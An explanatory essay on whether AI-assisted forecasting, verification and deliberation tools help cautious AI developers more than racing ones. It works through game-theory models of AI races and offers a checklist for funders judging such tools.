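# Choosing reasoning tools that help careful actors more than racing ones: risk estimates, verification, dissent and slow decisions

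## What it means for a reasoning tool to favor careful actors

A reasoning tool, or epistemic tool, is a method or piece of software that helps people find out what is true, predict, deliberate or decide. Examples include prediction markets, fact-checking systems, structured debates and arms inspections. People who worry about dangerous technologies, especially advanced AI, are interested in these tools because many of the disasters they fear would begin with a mistake, and better tools should mean fewer mistakes. But the people who create the danger can use these tools too.

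A cheap and accurate forecasting system shows the problem. *Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes one called "ambient superforecasting". (A superforecaster is someone with an exceptional record of predicting events.) The user types a question in ordinary words. The system turns it into several precise questions that events can settle, looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for recent information, and returns probabilities with an explanation.

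Suppose a regulator asks such a system how likely it is that the next generation of AI models will let an amateur break into a hospital's network. The system estimates 30% within a year. The regulator's staff had assumed 5%, so they bring a safety rule forward. A laboratory using the same system asks when its nearest rival will release a new model and whether any rule will take effect before then. The system answers "probably by June" and "probably not", so the laboratory cuts its safety testing from twelve weeks to four. In this invented example, the answers could all be accurate and useful to the users who asked, but the laboratory used them in a way that made the world more dangerous.

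Anyone deciding whether to fund this system faces sign uncertainty, meaning they do not know whether it does more good than harm. A donor who buys malaria nets may be unsure whether the gift saves one life or three, but can still be fairly confident that more nets are better than fewer. A funder facing sign uncertainty cannot be confident that more money is better, because it may do more harm.

### Careful actors and racing actors

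A race here means a contest in which each developer gains by being first, but going faster raises a danger they all share. Ordinary commercial competition also rewards being first, but going faster usually doesn't raise a shared danger.

A conditional cooperator would slow down if confident that rivals would too, while an unconditional racer would press ahead whatever rivals did. Conditional cooperators are the main kind of careful actor discussed here, but regulators and safety researchers also count as careful, even though they don't compete. A tool favors careful actors when its differential effect, the benefit from careful actors' use minus the harm from racing actors' use, is positive.

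These labels are hard to infer from behavior because they describe what someone would do in circumstances that may never arise. A conditional cooperator who expects nobody else to stop will race, and an observer can't distinguish them from an unconditional racer.

Many racers are probably reluctant. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), an essay giving one researcher's personal view, claims that the vast majority of powerful people do not want AI to take over, but that many of them underestimate the risk. The researcher's own probability of a takeover would more than halve if people were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk, meaning that their stated probabilities would match how often events happen.

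That is one person's judgment, with no survey behind it, and it leaves out a case. A chief executive can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still prefer a 5% risk run by their own firm to a 5% risk run by a competitor. Correcting this person's beliefs about the danger will not slow them down, because they need some assurance about the competitor. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) covers this situation, where sometimes every decision-maker would be happy with an agreement if they could trust the others to follow it.

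A developer may race out of ignorance, out of distrust, or because they think winning is worth the risk. Forecasts can help with ignorance and inspections with distrust. Neither gives a developer who simply wants to win a reason to slow down, and either might help them win.

A firm can also switch between being careful and racing. Suppose a laboratory has a year's lead, and its managers would gladly give up three months of it if everyone else paused for as long. Eighteen months later the lead is gone, investors are restless, and the same managers turn down the same offer. A frightening accident might make them willing again. Anyone who picks tools by sorting firms into good and bad users only once will be relying on outdated judgments.

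### Differential technological development

The idea that people can make the world safer by choosing which technologies to speed up is old. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces it to the Mohists of China's Warring States era, who spread knowledge of siege defense to make aggressive war impractical. The modern principle comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom observed that bans get broken. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. He argued that people can influence the speed, and perhaps the order, in which technologies arrive, so they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, he wanted vaccines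 and sensors to come before new biological weapons.

Bostrom returned to the principle in *Superintelligence* (2014), which later writers often cite as its origin. Wen (2024), summarizing the strategy, quotes a 2019 version of the principle. Wen also quotes a point that is important for reasoning tools, that a technology's effect depends on when it arrives, who develops it and in what context, as well as whether it arrives.

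Bostrom's 2002 paper makes two claims that seem to conflict when applied to forecasting systems, although he did not present them that way. He held that a development which advances offense and defense equally is neutral for security unless responsible countries are the ones who make it, and a forecasting system seems to fit that description. He also listed intelligence augmentation and information technology among the things most worth promoting, because they make people smarter individually and collectively. Both claims can hold for reasoning tools only if ignorance causes more of the danger than bad incentives do. Being smarter makes developers safer when they run a risk because they have not understood it, but it makes them faster when they understand the risk and expect a rival to run it anyway.

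Twenty years later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into a framework for research funders and regulators. They ask how a change in the relative timing of innovations could reduce a specific risk. Risk-increasing technologies may deserve delay. The technologies worth advancing are risk-reducing ones, which either make the dangerous technology safer or defend against it, and substitutes, which replace it. Sandberg, who is one of the co-authors, gives examples of each in his own chapter:

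- A safety technology modifies the risky one. From the 1960s, coded locks called permissive action links reduced the chance that someone would misuse a nuclear weapon.
- A defensive technology leaves the risky one as it is and limits the damage, as seat belts and airbags do.
- A substitute delivers the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

A safety technology does little for people who do not want it. Sandberg notes that the military resented the nuclear locks, that installation lagged for years, and that officers may have set the codes to a row of zeros.

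Whether the framework covers reasoning tools is partly a matter of definition. In a forum post announcing their preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues saw merit in a broad reading of "technology" that includes methods, techniques and principles of institution design. Sandberg lists trustworthy verification methods among the safety technologies. A forecasting system fits less well. Sandberg thinks the approach works best when a technology acts directly on the problem and people can assess the result by fairly uncontroversial criteria. He thinks it works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict, and fails in contests that are zero-sum or that people believe to be so. Forecasting is highly general-purpose, and a race to be first is zero-sum in at least one respect, since only one developer can win it. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Risk-sensitive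 innovation*, which also gives the approach its new name, Sandbrink et al. (2024) say only that anticipating a technology's impact and changing its timing are "sometimes viable".

Experts have misjudged whether a technology would be good or bad on balance before. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him that the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in building the stealth bomber. Sandberg tells this story as a caution, but he still thinks some prediction is possible, since nobody seriously doubts that solar power is roughly good or that a new long-lived poison is roughly bad.

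Sandberg also points out that a good project needs only one willing funder, even if all the others wrongly turn it down. He calls this the positive side of the "unilateralist's curse". The curse itself applies to harmful projects. Suppose ten funders independently consider a harmful tool, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one (again, illustrative numbers). The chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Uncertainty about whether a tool would do more good than harm is therefore a reason to compare notes with other funders before acting, particularly if several have already declined it.

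### Asymmetric weapons

Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* gives a reason to think that reasoning tools inherently favor the side that is right. It distinguishes symmetric weapons, which work equally well for either side, from asymmetric ones, which work better for the side that is right. Violence is symmetric because a bad person's punch lands as hard as a good person's. Rhetoric and moving documentaries are symmetric too, since a tobacco company can commission a documentary as easily as a health agency can. Logical debate is asymmetric because, done properly, it can only prove things that are true. Alexander argued that without asymmetric weapons, the right side wins only by luck.

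Alexander set strict conditions for good debate. Two people with opposing views both have to choose to talk to each other. Each has to respect the other and accept that they might be the one who is wrong. They should have no audience to play to, and they have to agree on a subject and stick to it. Alexander conceded that these conditions "may or may not ever happen in real life", and that even good debate is slow and wins partial victories.

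His best example comes from science. One pair of researchers had found that correcting people's false beliefs made them hold those beliefs more strongly, and another pair had failed to find the effect. The four designed a larger study together, checked the results independently, and found that fact-checking generally did not backfire.

An obvious objection is that real debate seldom looks like this, and Alexander made a version of it himself in a later Slate Star Codex essay, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*. Unlimited thought might lead to the truth, he wrote, but each extra bit of thought need not bring people closer to it. If the easy arguments favor the wrong side and the hard ones favor the right side, a moderate amount of honest debate can move people away from the truth. His example is higher pay for members of Congress, which he thinks would pay for itself many times over but would lose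 any shouting match on television. *Asymmetric Weapons*, a wiki entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, records a similar warning from Davis Kingsley that a method can be asymmetric in favor of the bad side.

Forethought's 2024 essay proposed measuring "asymmetric persuasion", meaning how well an AI persuades people of true things compared with how well it persuades them of anything, and pointed to an early test in which models seemed significantly better at arguing for the truth. Later results are less encouraging. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that truth and falsehood were equally persuasive when listeners began with low confidence, while falsehood was relatively less persuasive when they were already confident of the truth. The gap between true and false claims appeared in conversations but not when people received only hints, which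 fits Alexander's emphasis on two-way conversation. It was also smaller for AI persuaders than for human ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) examined the hope that models, which persuade by supplying a great deal of evidence, would do best where real evidence is plentiful, and found that they can also effectively persuade people of conspiracy theories. The low-confidence result matters most for a race, because few people have firm and correct beliefs about whether an untried AI system is dangerous.

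Alexander's asymmetry favors people who are right, but even a tool that did this perfectly would not necessarily favor careful people. Dan, of the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches reasoning techniques, extended the idea from debate to private thinking, saying that a rationality technique helps a person get more done in cases where getting more done is a good idea. In a race, cutting a month of testing can be a good idea for the firm and a bad one for everybody else, and an unconditional racer who reasons flawlessly will see that and still cut the month.

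### What Forethought proposed

Forethought has made the most detailed attempt to turn these ideas into a list of things to build. Its 2025 essay named three kinds of AI applications that could reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. Epistemic applications, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, help people see a problem coming. Coordination-enabling applications, such as automated negotiation and treaty verification, help them agree on what to do. Risk-targeted applications address specific hazards, for instance by automating research on AI safety.

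Forethought concedes that the market will eventually build most of the valuable tools, and that outside effort may speed them up by only months. Speeding them up can still matter, because when AI improves quickly, a few months can decide whether a protective capability arrives before the dangerous one it is meant to offset. The 2025 essay also says that coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort others with credible threats.

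Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (February 2026) moved from clusters to particular products, in five groups. It is easy to imagine racing actors using these products too, though Forethought discusses misuse mainly for the strategic and coordination tools.

| Group | Example | A racing developer could use it to |
|---|---|---|
| Collective epistemics | A record of how reliable each speaker has been on a topic | Learn which claims people check, and mislead elsewhere |
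| "Angels-on-the-shoulder" | Automatic briefings before a decision | Make commercial decisions faster |
| Strategic awareness | Forecasts on demand, automated analysis of public information | Predict a rival's release date or a regulator's next move |
| Coordination | A neutral system that finds deals from confidential information | Assemble a small alliance against everyone else |
| Assurance and privacy | Monitoring that confirms compliance without exposing secrets | Win trust for one promise while breaking another |

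Forethought calls strategic-awareness tools "double-edged swords" that could empower unsavory actors as much as society at large, or more. The tools could help schemers plan, and if more computing power keeps producing better answers, they could also let the richest users outmaneuver everyone else. Forethought's best guess is that building them does good overall, but it describes that guess as a judgment call worth revisiting. Its main safeguard is broad distribution, on the theory that a public with good analysis is harder to manipulate. That addresses the worry about one actor knowing more than the rest, but not the problem in the story of the regulator and the laboratory, in which everyone had the same system.

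### Accuracy, users and the race

Arguments about these tools tend to conflate three questions: whether the tool is accurate, who uses it, and how its use affects a race. Answering one settles very little about the others. An accurate forecast may reach only the firm that can pay for it. A careful ministry may rely on a forecast that is wrong but stated with confidence, a danger Forethought takes seriously because current AI systems often fail to detect when a question lies outside their knowledge. A sound forecast used by a careful actor can still speed up a race if it shows that a rival is close behind. Most published evidence about reasoning tools concerns accuracy, which is the easiest of the three to measure.

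Four kinds of tool matter most for the race to build advanced AI, and they fail in different ways. Risk estimates put a probability on catastrophe and are most useful for correcting a developer who races out of ignorance. Verification checks a rival's claims about its own conduct against evidence the rival cannot easily fake, which gives a reason to stop to a developer who would do so if its rivals did but doesn't trust them. Deliberation tools combine many people's views, and the good ones keep a minority's objection visible instead of averaging it away. Decision-support tools can hold a choice open long enough for doubts to surface if they are designed to, but most products sold under that name are marketed as ways to decide faster.

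## Work out what new information does to a race

Forecasts, inspection reports and dissenting opinions all give decision-makers information. More information can't hurt a person who decides alone, but in a race it can leave every developer worse off, because each one also reacts to what the others know.

### Why a lone decision-maker never loses by learning

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational person should always prefer collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had published a forerunner of the argument in 1931 (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

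Suppose a laboratory with no rivals must decide whether to release a model that it thinks is 70% likely to be safe. Releasing a safe model is worth 10, releasing an unsafe one is worth −30, and holding back is worth 0. Releasing is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average, so the laboratory holds back. Now suppose a free test can show for certain whether the model is safe. The laboratory would release the model only if it was safe, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. A weaker test would be worth less, but no free test could bring the average below 0, because the laboratory could always ignore the result and hold back.

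Good's proof generalizes this. Someone who sees the evidence first can pick the best action for each result, so on average they do at least as well as someone who must pick one action for all results.

In the early 1950s, David Blackwell showed that one experiment is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker exactly when adding random noise to the first one's results would reproduce the second's. So no decision-maker does better with a noisy copy of a forecast than with the original.

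Good's result requires that the evidence be free and that gathering it not change the events that determine the payoff. A race can break the second condition, because when a laboratory buys a forecast, its rival may behave differently in response.

### How knowledge can hurt a group

The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that a community should pay an outsider nothing to tell everyone at once what the future holds, if people can trade with each other but cannot use the forecast to produce anything more. Any one person would still pay to hear the forecast before the others, because they could trade on it.

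New information can even leave a group worse off. Suppose one farmer's crop thrives in wet years and another's in dry years. Each earns 100 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, so before the season they agree to split their earnings, which guarantees each of them 50. If a perfect forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer who expects a good year will refuse. Before the forecast is published, each farmer therefore has an even chance of ending up with 100 or nothing. Both would prefer the sure 50, so both would rather nobody published the forecast, even though it is free, accurate and available to both.

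Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, studied the outsider who has the information, called the maven. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing their own choice alone. They measured the maven's power to manipulate the game by which outcomes the maven could make the only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players. A company that sells forecasts to several competing laboratories is in the maven's position, whether or not it wants to steer them.

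### A race between two developers

All the payoffs in this example are invented. Two developers, A and B, each choose to race or to restrain themselves. If both restrain, each gets 6. If only one races, the racer gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 5. If anyone races, a catastrophe follows with probability p, and it costs each developer 20, so each loses 20p on average. A's payoffs are:

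| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6 | −20p |
| A races | 10 − 20p | 5 − 20p |

If B restrains, A prefers racing when 10 − 20p is more than 6, or when p is below 0.2. If B races, A prefers racing at any value of p, because 5 − 20p is always 5 more than −20p.

When p is below 0.2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 5 − 20p when they could have had 6. Above 0.2, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each developer does better by holding back if the other does too. Both holding back is then an equilibrium, but so is both racing.

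In a stag hunt A's choice depends on q, A's confidence that B will restrain. Restraint is worth 6q − 20p(1 − q) on average, and racing is worth 5 + 5q − 20p. Restraint comes out ahead when

q > 5 / (1 + 20p).

A needs to be at least 83% confident in B if p = 0.25, 56% if p = 0.4, and still 24% if p = 1.

Evidence about danger changes p, and evidence about the rival, which inspection can provide, changes q. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.15 changes nobody's choice, while raising it from 0.15 to 0.25 makes restraint possible, but only between developers who trust each other a great deal. Experiments have tested whether people respond to a published probability the way this formula implies, and they may not. If they did, a risk estimate would do the most good where p was already near or above the threshold and some trust existed.

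*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organization RAND, analyzes a very similar game. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter economically or militarily. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. Suppose being first is worth 20 more than being second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. Accelerating alone then adds 5 to that country's expected payoff. If the shared harm from the danger is below 5, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 5, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

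Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if careful development pays well in the meantime. So where the prize for being first outweighs the shared cost, a forecast that AGI is close makes restraint harder, because fewer years remain in which to benefit from careful development. Their model assumes that the two countries agree about the benefits and dangers, and that being second brings no advantage. Root (2026) likewise finds, in the later RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that adding shared risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation.

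How high p must be depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. A 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, sets the value of mutual restraint at zero. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post considers both ratios plausible and concludes that an agreement to pause is feasible in principle. A commenter objected that some leaders may value winning enormously, for instance because they expect advanced AI to keep them from dying of old age.

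Fear of coming second raises the trust needed but leaves the threshold unchanged. If the developer who restrains alone gets −5 instead of 0, the confidence A needs at p = 0.4 rises from 56% to 71%, while the threshold in the two-developer game stays at 0.2. A tool that makes leaders more aware of what they would lose by coming second can undo what a risk estimate achieves.

Restraint never benefits A when B is certain to race, because the game assumes that one racer creates as much danger as two. Joining adds nothing to the danger, so A might as well compete for the prize. If each racer instead has a separate probability p of causing the catastrophe, A adds p − p² to the danger by joining. This is at most 0.25, which gives A an expected loss of 5, the same as its gain from joining, so restraint still never does better. But if A would lose 40 in a catastrophe instead of 20, staying out is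 better for any p between about 0.15 and 0.85, even when B is certain to race. The LessWrong author makes the same point in a comment, saying that restraint can win outright if a loser's AI can also cause disaster. How much danger a second racer adds is therefore worth investigating, because a developer who learned that it was large would have a reason to stop without any agreement.

### Who learns the danger, and who knows that they learned it

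Now suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, and neither developer knows which. Its average is 0.25, so both can restrain and get 6 each. The table shows the average results if someone learns the true value, assuming the developers restrain whenever mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

| Who learns the true p | A's payoff | B's payoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 6 | 0% |
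| Both, openly | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5% |
| A alone, and B doesn't suspect | 7 | 2 | 5% |
| A alone, and B knows that A has found out | 0 | 0 | 25% |

When both learn that p is 0.1, both race and get 3 each. Without this information, they would not have raced. As in the farmers' problem, a more accurate risk estimate does not necessarily make a race safer.

The outcome in the last row is worse. B knows that A will race if p turns out to be 0.1. Even if A restrains when p is 0.4, B does better on average by racing. Restraining gives B −2 when p is 0.1 and 6 when p is 0.4, an average of 2, while racing gives B 3 and 2, an average of 2.5. A expects B to race, so A races too, even after learning that p is 0.4. A would have been better off not receiving the information, or at least convincing B that it had not.

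In *The Positive Value of Information*, the game theorist Abraham Neyman (1991) objected that the usual description of such cases compares equilibria of two different games. If both situations are placed inside one larger game, a player cannot end up worse off when only that player's information improves. The table is consistent with this, since A gains by learning in secret and the loss comes from B knowing that A has learned. A forecasting system's effect therefore depends partly on whether rivals know who is using it, and a funder who announces a grant tells them.

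The comparison also depends on what the developers were doing beforehand. If both were already racing because they distrusted each other, each was getting 0 on average, and publishing p raises that to 4.5 if the worse figure scares them into restraint. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points out that when a game has several equilibria, there is no well-defined way to compare it before and after new information, because the choice of which equilibria to compare is arbitrary. A funder who wants to know whether an estimate will help should therefore ask how the developers behave now.

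In some games more information helps everyone. *Positive value of information in games* (2003) describes one class of them, in which a single outcome is best for every player. The two-developer game has such an outcome when p is above 0.2, because each developer then prefers mutual restraint to anything else. Below 0.2, each would rather race alone. So it is safer to publish details about a danger that everyone already accepts is above the threshold than to publish the first estimate of whether it is.

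### Learning who is ahead

Developers also want to know how close their rivals are. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The best performer wins, and a disaster follows with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level. The model also includes enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, to 1, where it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

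Armstrong and his co-authors found that danger increased as teams learned more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. Suppose two teams can see each other's capabilities. The laggard can win by cutting safety, but doing so raises the risk that its own technology causes a disaster. It will therefore cut safety only to the point where winning is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. With enmity of 0.9, that point is one-tenth of the leader's safety level. The leader can be safer than the laggard by exactly the gap in capability without losing its lead, so its safety level is the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap is 0.45, the leader chooses 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the gap is 0.09, the leader chooses 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%.

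A strong team that knows only its own capability assumes that it is probably ahead and uses its advantage to be safer, even when a rival is right behind it. The danger then comes from races in which both teams are weak. Evenly matched teams are more common than pairs of weak ones, so knowing the rival's capability too tends to be more dangerous.

The size of the effect depends on how much capabilities vary. I worked through the model's formulas for two teams with enmity of 0.9.

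If capabilities range from 0 to 3, the chance of disaster is about 27% when the teams can see each other's capabilities and 13% when they can't. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the chance is 63% when they can and 65% when they can't, so secrecy no longer helps.

Armstrong's model also assumes that the tiniest lead wins for certain. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption. In its model, two states compete, and a number m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably better performance wins. At m = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives about a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives about 95%. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

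Emery-Xu and colleagues found that showing states each other's capabilities makes them compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. The overall effect depends on decisiveness (m), which is how strongly a lead in capability determines who wins. When a small lead nearly guarantees victory, openness is more dangerous than secrecy, provided enmity is high and capabilities vary enough. When luck plays a bigger part, openness is safer, because close rivals who can see each other gain little from cutting safety and become more careful. In the example they plot, the switch comes at m = 6. States that don't know even their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

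Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast the remaining work fairly well. Emery-Xu and colleagues link that certainty to the Manhattan Project's growing budget and to its willingness to continue despite Edward Teller's fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere. So research that clarifies how effort turns into progress could make a race more dangerous even if it reveals nothing about any particular rival.

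They also give a historical example for each combination of secrecy and distance. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was slightly behind, sped up its own program and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons program hidden, and no rival raced to match it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up.

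The missile race of the late 1950s is the most useful case for anyone building forecasting tools. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds by 1959. The United States built quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information would have calmed that race, but the Americans lacked a way to check Khrushchev's boast, and a better forecast based on it might not have helped. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these four cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that its mechanisms are possible but don't test it. The model also runs only once, with capabilities fixed in advance.

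A rival that is far behind can still be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modeled a race in which both sides know each other's capabilities and found that a larger gap lowers the danger when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A hostile rival that is far behind may prefer a reckless attempt to certain defeat. North Korea, which started its nuclear program from far behind, fits the high-enmity case better. Before publishing a ranking of developers, it would help to know how hostile the lowest-ranked ones are toward the leaders.

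Stafford and his co-authors also treat safety and research progress as complements, meaning that investing in one makes the other more worthwhile. This raises the problem of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it. Suppose both developers in the two-developer game hold back at p = 0.25, and then a safety discovery cuts p to 0.15. Racing is now the better choice for each developer whatever the other does. Both race, each developer's payoff falls from 6 to 2, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 15%. A discovery that cut p to 0.01 would still start a race, but each developer would get 4.8 and the chance of catastrophe would be only 1%. If both developers were already racing, any cut in p would be a gain. Safety findings are therefore most troublesome when they remove only part of the risk and reach developers who are holding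 back.

### Racing at a loss

A developer can fully understand the danger and still race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but slows them down. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

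A firm in that position needs evidence about its rivals more than it needs a better risk estimate. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and that all of them may end up better off. The model is about market structure and resources, so it doesn't directly show what happens when firms learn more about each other.

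Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two players compete to deploy AGI, which requires an investment of I, is worth V, and turns out to be safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, both players suffer ruin worth −D. The follower gets none of V unless the leader has to share it. Without sharing, the leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. The ruin term is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following, and the player deploys as soon as V exceeds I/π.

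Suppose I is 1, π is 0.8 and D is 100 (again, invented numbers). A player will deploy once AGI is worth 1.25, although deployment doesn't break even until AGI is worth 26.25. Tan calls the range between those two values the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the break-even value to 51.25 but leaves the trigger at 1.25, so learning that the catastrophe would be twice as bad doesn't change when anyone deploys. Tan also expects that limited disasters, or "warning shots", wouldn't stop the race, because the winner would still take everything.

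Tan's result that D cancels out corresponds to the column of the two-developer game in which the rival is certain to race. Tan compares leading only with following, and says that a rival's acceleration is the default once a race is under way. Abraham and colleagues let both sides hold back, and in their model mutual restraint is stable if the shared danger is large enough. The disagreement is mostly about whether mutual restraint is still possible, that is, about the value of q. D also cancels only if the rival's system is exactly as safe as the player's own. If holding back meant that the rival would deploy later, after more safety research, waiting would reduce the danger, and D would matter again.

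Tan does consider players who think their own safety work is better than their rival's. Leading then has an extra value of D multiplied by the difference in safety, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With D at 100, a player who rates its own system 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70% gains a premium of 10. It would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing, to stop the rival from deploying first. Learning that the catastrophe would be worse gives this player a reason to hurry. This might be the most worrying result for anyone who publishes risk estimates, since several leaders of AI companies have justified competing by saying that someone less careful would otherwise win. An independent comparison of safety practices could remove the premium if the player has overrated its own safety, but it could also confirm that the player is safer.

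Tan's view of monitoring resembles Emery-Xu and colleagues' result about distance. If a player can confirm that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, it can prioritize safety. If monitoring shows that the rival is nearly ready, the player behind may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan proposes combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. With the numbers above, the follower would need to receive about 49% of the value before the leader would wait as long as is best for the two players together.

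### Which way each kind of information pushes

The table sorts information by content. Any direction of effect given for the two-developer game holds only under that game's assumptions, and the published models are also theoretical.

| Information about | Two-developer game | Published models |
|---|---|---|
| The shared danger | Calms the race if p turns out to be above 0.2 and some trust exists. Can start a race if p turns out to be below 0.2. | Abraham and colleagues: calms once the shared cost exceeds the gain from accelerating alone. Tan: no effect, or speeds up a player who thinks itself safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: firms may race even at negative expected value. |
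| Relative position | Not included | Armstrong and co-authors: raises danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues: calms if rivals are far apart and sharpens if they are close, with net harm only in highly decisive races. Stafford and co-authors: a large gap is dangerous if enmity is high. Tan: calms early, then sets off a sprint near the end. |
| The rival's conduct | Above p = 0.2, evidence of restraint calms and evidence of racing sharpens. Below 0.2, no effect. | Abraham and colleagues: the same pattern. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: a credible commitment to caution slows rivals. |
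| How to go faster | Sharpens. If racing alone paid 14 instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. | Emery-Xu and colleagues: sharpens if it makes progress more predictable, and so the race more decisive. |
| How to be safer | Lowers the danger if both already race. Can start a race if it takes p below 0.2. | Stafford and co-authors: risk compensation can offset the gain. Tan: the gap between what players do and what would be best for both shrinks as safety improves, but a player who thinks only its own system is safer hurries. |

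## Score a tool before backing it

Whether a tool calms a race depends on what people learn from it, who learns it and how they were already behaving. A funder can't work through a game-theory model for every proposal, but can name the users and the decision the tool would change, ask seven questions about how it works, and put rough numbers on the benefit and harm to see how easily the answer changes. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation and AI, invites work on whether developers can advance beneficial cooperative capabilities ahead of harmful ones, and on whether particular capabilities do more good than harm.

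### Name the users and the decision

A proposal to "improve forecasting of AI risk" doesn't specify who would use the forecasts or for what decision, so nobody can work out how it would affect a race. It is easier to assess a proposal to give a laboratory's head of safety, two weeks before each release meeting, a probability that the new model could help an amateur make a pathogen. Because the user, decision and date are clear, a reviewer can ask whether the head of safety has the power to delay a release. If not, the estimate does little good however accurate it is.

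The funder should then write the same sentence for the least welcome user who could plausibly get the tool. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes an AI facilitator that privately interviews 3 to 300 people, maps where they agree and disagree, and keeps revising a proposal until most of them can accept it. A laboratory's safety board could use it to bring out an engineer's doubts before a launch, but executives from three laboratories could also use it to agree on what to tell a legislature.

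A tool's effect also depends on what each user would do without it. The facilitator adds little to the executives' plans if they already have dinner together every month, but it adds a lot if the engineer has no other safe way to object.

### Seven questions about how the tool works

1. Do its users learn about a danger they share, or about how to win?
2. Does it work only if rivals take part?
3. If everyone had it, would that cancel the misuse?
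4. Does it speed up AI development itself?
5. Would someone build it anyway?
6. Can people notice its mistakes and undo them?
7. Can it conceal a plan as easily as expose one?

A published test of whether AI models can help amateurs make pathogens passes the question about danger and winning, because it concerns a risk that every developer shares. A system that predicts a rival's release date fails. General forecasting systems can predict both shared risks and rivals' plans. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained one called OpenForecaster on about 50,000 questions that language models wrote from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. They expect such systems to help with government policy, corporate planning and financial risk. A funder who cares about danger would do better to pay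 for a public set of forecasts about AI accidents than for a system that answers any question a subscriber asks.

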